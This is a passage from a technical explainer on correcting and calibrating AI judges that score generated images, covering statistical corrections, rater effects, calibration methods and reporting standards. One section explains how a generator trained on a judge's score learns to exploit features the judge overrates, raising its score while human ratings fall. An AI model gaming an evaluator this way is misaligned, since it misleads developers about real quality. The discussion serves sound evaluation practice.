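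*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) corrects each group separately, mainly to make the overall average more precise. In a test on text summaries, 300 ratings with a judge gave about the same precision as 600 without one. The paper recommends allocating ratings in proportion to each group's share of the data multiplied by the standard deviation of y − λf in that group. This allocation is best for the overall average but poor for small groups. The Nepali kitchens would get 28 of 281 ratings, and their average would have a margin of 4.5 points. An equal split would reduce that margin to about 2 points, while the margin for the overall average would rise only from 1.4 to 1.8.

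All these sample sizes assume that the ratings are independent, which they aren't if a few people do all the rating. Suppose a quarter of the variance of 144 comes from some raters being stricter than others. If five people rate all 142 Nepali kitchens, differences in strictness contribute 36 / 5, or 7.2, to the variance of the average, however many pictures they rate. The margin then grows from 2 points to about 5.5. Recruiting more raters reduces it much more than giving the same five people more pictures.

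Correcting the averages doesn't help a judge tell good Nepali kitchens from faulty ones. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead adjusts the judge's confidence in each verdict, using patterns in its past errors. In tests on five sets of paired text answers, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The method can find some biased groups by itself, but adding labels for which answer was longer cut the remaining length-related error by about another third. Its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and it may not protect groups missing from the rated data.

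### Reusing old ratings for a new generator

Measuring a judge's error once and applying the correction to every later generator saves money on human ratings, but whether this works depends on what has changed since the error was measured.

For yes-or-no verdicts, an alternative to the difference correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct pictures it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong pictures it rejects). The Rogan–Gladen formula, originally for medical tests, is

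share correct = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a correction measured on one generator can fail on another. Their example is a judge that passes 90% of correct pictures (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). If an old generator gets half of its pictures right, the judge passes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%, so the difference correction is −10 points. If a new generator gets 90% right, the judge passes 84%. Applying the old correction gives 74%, which is further from the truth than the raw score. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct figure, (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 90%, because it uses the judge's error rates, which stayed the same.

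The formula has this advantage but is less precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a fresh random sample the difference correction has lower variance than the formula in large samples. Lee and colleagues derive a condition that a judge must meet before the Rogan–Gladen estimate can beat the same number of ratings used alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%. In their test on chatbot answers, none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

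The formula also fails if the error rates change with the generator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with two language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gave a deficit of 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction increased the error because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, and dividing by a number below 1 enlarges any error in the numerator. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

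GenEval carries the same risk because its errors differ by generator. Correcting its scores with a shared J of 0.7 would widen Bagel's false lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 3.4 points to 4.9.

Using separate ratings for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in Fiedler's test, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Three of its four intervals, across two judges and two sample sizes, missed the true value. A new sample for each generator is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison when the judge is this poor.

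### Whose opinion, and whose incentives

The correction brings the judge's average score to the average the chosen raters would give. If five people in Oslo rate the images of Nepali kitchens, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of opinion in Oslo, not in Nepal. Raters from different regions disagree about what represents a place well, so the developer has to decide whose view counts before calculating the correction.

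The correction also does not protect a generator that the developer trains on the judge's score. Suppose both raters and judge give the pictures an average of 70 before training, and afterwards the judge gives 84 and the raters 66. Because the averages matched in the old sample, the developer applies no correction and reports a gain of 14 points. The developer can discover the 4-point loss by having raters score a new sample, but only after training has made the pictures worse.

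Adding the correction to the reward doesn't solve this. Adding the same number of points to every picture doesn't change the differences in score between pictures, which training depends on. Adding 12 points only to Nepali kitchens would remove the initial incentive to draw Norwegian ones instead, but the generator could still learn to exploit any other feature that the judge overrates. As it does, the 12-point correction may also become inaccurate. Choosing the best of several pictures causes a similar problem, so raters should score a sample of the chosen pictures rather than a sample of everything the generator drew.

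### Calibration with few or no ratings

A developer who can't afford hundreds of ratings can still make a judge's stated confidence more reliable. A well-calibrated judge is right, for example, about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, ICCV 2025) presents a method for improving calibration. The method prompts the judge with several wordings of the same question and weights the answers according to the kind of image.

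The method first uses CLIP's image features to sort unrated pictures into groups, such as landscapes or science-fiction scenes. It then uses a few human choices between pairs of pictures to learn how much weight each wording should get in each group. For a new pair, the judge's confidence that picture A is better is

P(A is better) = sum over groups z of P(z | picture) × sum over wordings a of w(z, a) × P(A is better | pair, a)

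where w(z, a) is the weight of wording a in group z. A picture can belong partly to several groups. One wording that asked the judge to act as a landscape artist, for example, received the highest weight for pastel drawings of fields.

Slyman and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 14,400 pairs from HPSv2. The table shows results with ten wordings and 20 human choices. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy. The last column comes from a separate test on *MJ-BENCH* pictures of different people. Neither picture should win in that test, so the ideal confidence is 50%.

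| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Confidence when neither should win (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording at random | 66.7 | 0.260 | 83.9 |
| The wording that did best on the 20 choices | 81.2 | 0.127 | 83.1 |
| Plain average of ten wordings | 80.4 | 0.142 | 65.6 |
| Same weights for all images | 81.0 | 0.114 | 71.5 |
| Weights by image group | 82.0 | 0.091 | 70.5 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from averaging across wordings instead of picking one at random. A plain average, which needs no human ratings, adds 13.7 points, and weighting by image adds another 1.6. The weighting helps calibration more, reducing the error by about a third compared with the plain average. With 20 wordings, five human choices worked almost as well as 50 (errors of 0.080 and 0.076).

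It is less clear how much the image groups contribute. Results hardly changed between 4 groups and 64. As published, the formulas also pull the new method's weights towards equality more strongly than those of the older method, which uses the same weights for all images. This stronger pull may explain part of the new method's lead.

The test with pictures of people is weak evidence about demographic bias. The plain average came closest to 50%, but lower confidence doesn't show that the judge stopped favouring one group. A judge that picks the man in every pair with 55% confidence would look nearly perfect in this test. The human choices in this part were also artificial, since the "worse" pictures were blurred or otherwise damaged copies.

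*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a method that can be applied without human ratings. A text judge criticises its own verdict for one named bias and then decides again. For Gemma 4 26B, this raised accuracy on a test of bias towards long answers from 76.4% to 91.6%. However, the developer has to know which bias to name, and reconsidering can't supply cultural knowledge that the judge lacks.

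If the judge's confidence is well calibrated, a developer can send doubtful cases to human raters and accept the rest. But the raters then never see the errors the judge makes with high confidence, so finding those still requires a random sample that includes confident verdicts.

### What a report should state

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) names its judge, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and the exact compressed release it used. It reports that the judge agreed with Claude's labels on 86.2% of statements, with a 95% interval of 82.9% to 89.4%. Because Claude is also a model, readers would also need a figure for agreement with people. Independent ratings are more important here because the paper tests Qwen-Image-2.1, a generator from the judge's own family.

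*Qwen-Image-Bench* publishes its judge's settings and compares the judge's rankings of generators with those of experts. For creative generation, the rank correlation was 0.92 with Chinese prompts and 0.90 with English ones. This supports the order of the generators but can't rule out error that varies by group. The judge and some of the generators it ranks share the Qwen name, which a report should state next to the scores.

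Fiedler's statistical checklist for reports covers whether and how the scores are corrected, whether models share the same calibration ratings, what the intervals include, and how sensitivity and specificity differ between models. A report on judges of generated images should also describe the raters, the scoring prompt and the groups shown.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact version, settings and date of use |
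| Scoring prompt | Full wording, any rubric or examples, and the order of the pictures |
| Score | Raw and corrected averages, the formula, and the margin of error |
| Agreement with people | Results for each group and generator, with the number of ratings and the agreement among raters |
| Raters | How many, where they come from, how the team recruited them, and what instructions they received |
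| Ties to the generator | Shared developer, model family, components or training data, and any use of the judge for training or selection |

If the numbers for a group are poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the formula with the most favourable result. For example, a developer who has 28 rated Nepali kitchens and finds a corrected gap of 3 points, with a margin of 4.5 points, should report that the sample is too small to tell whether the gap is real.
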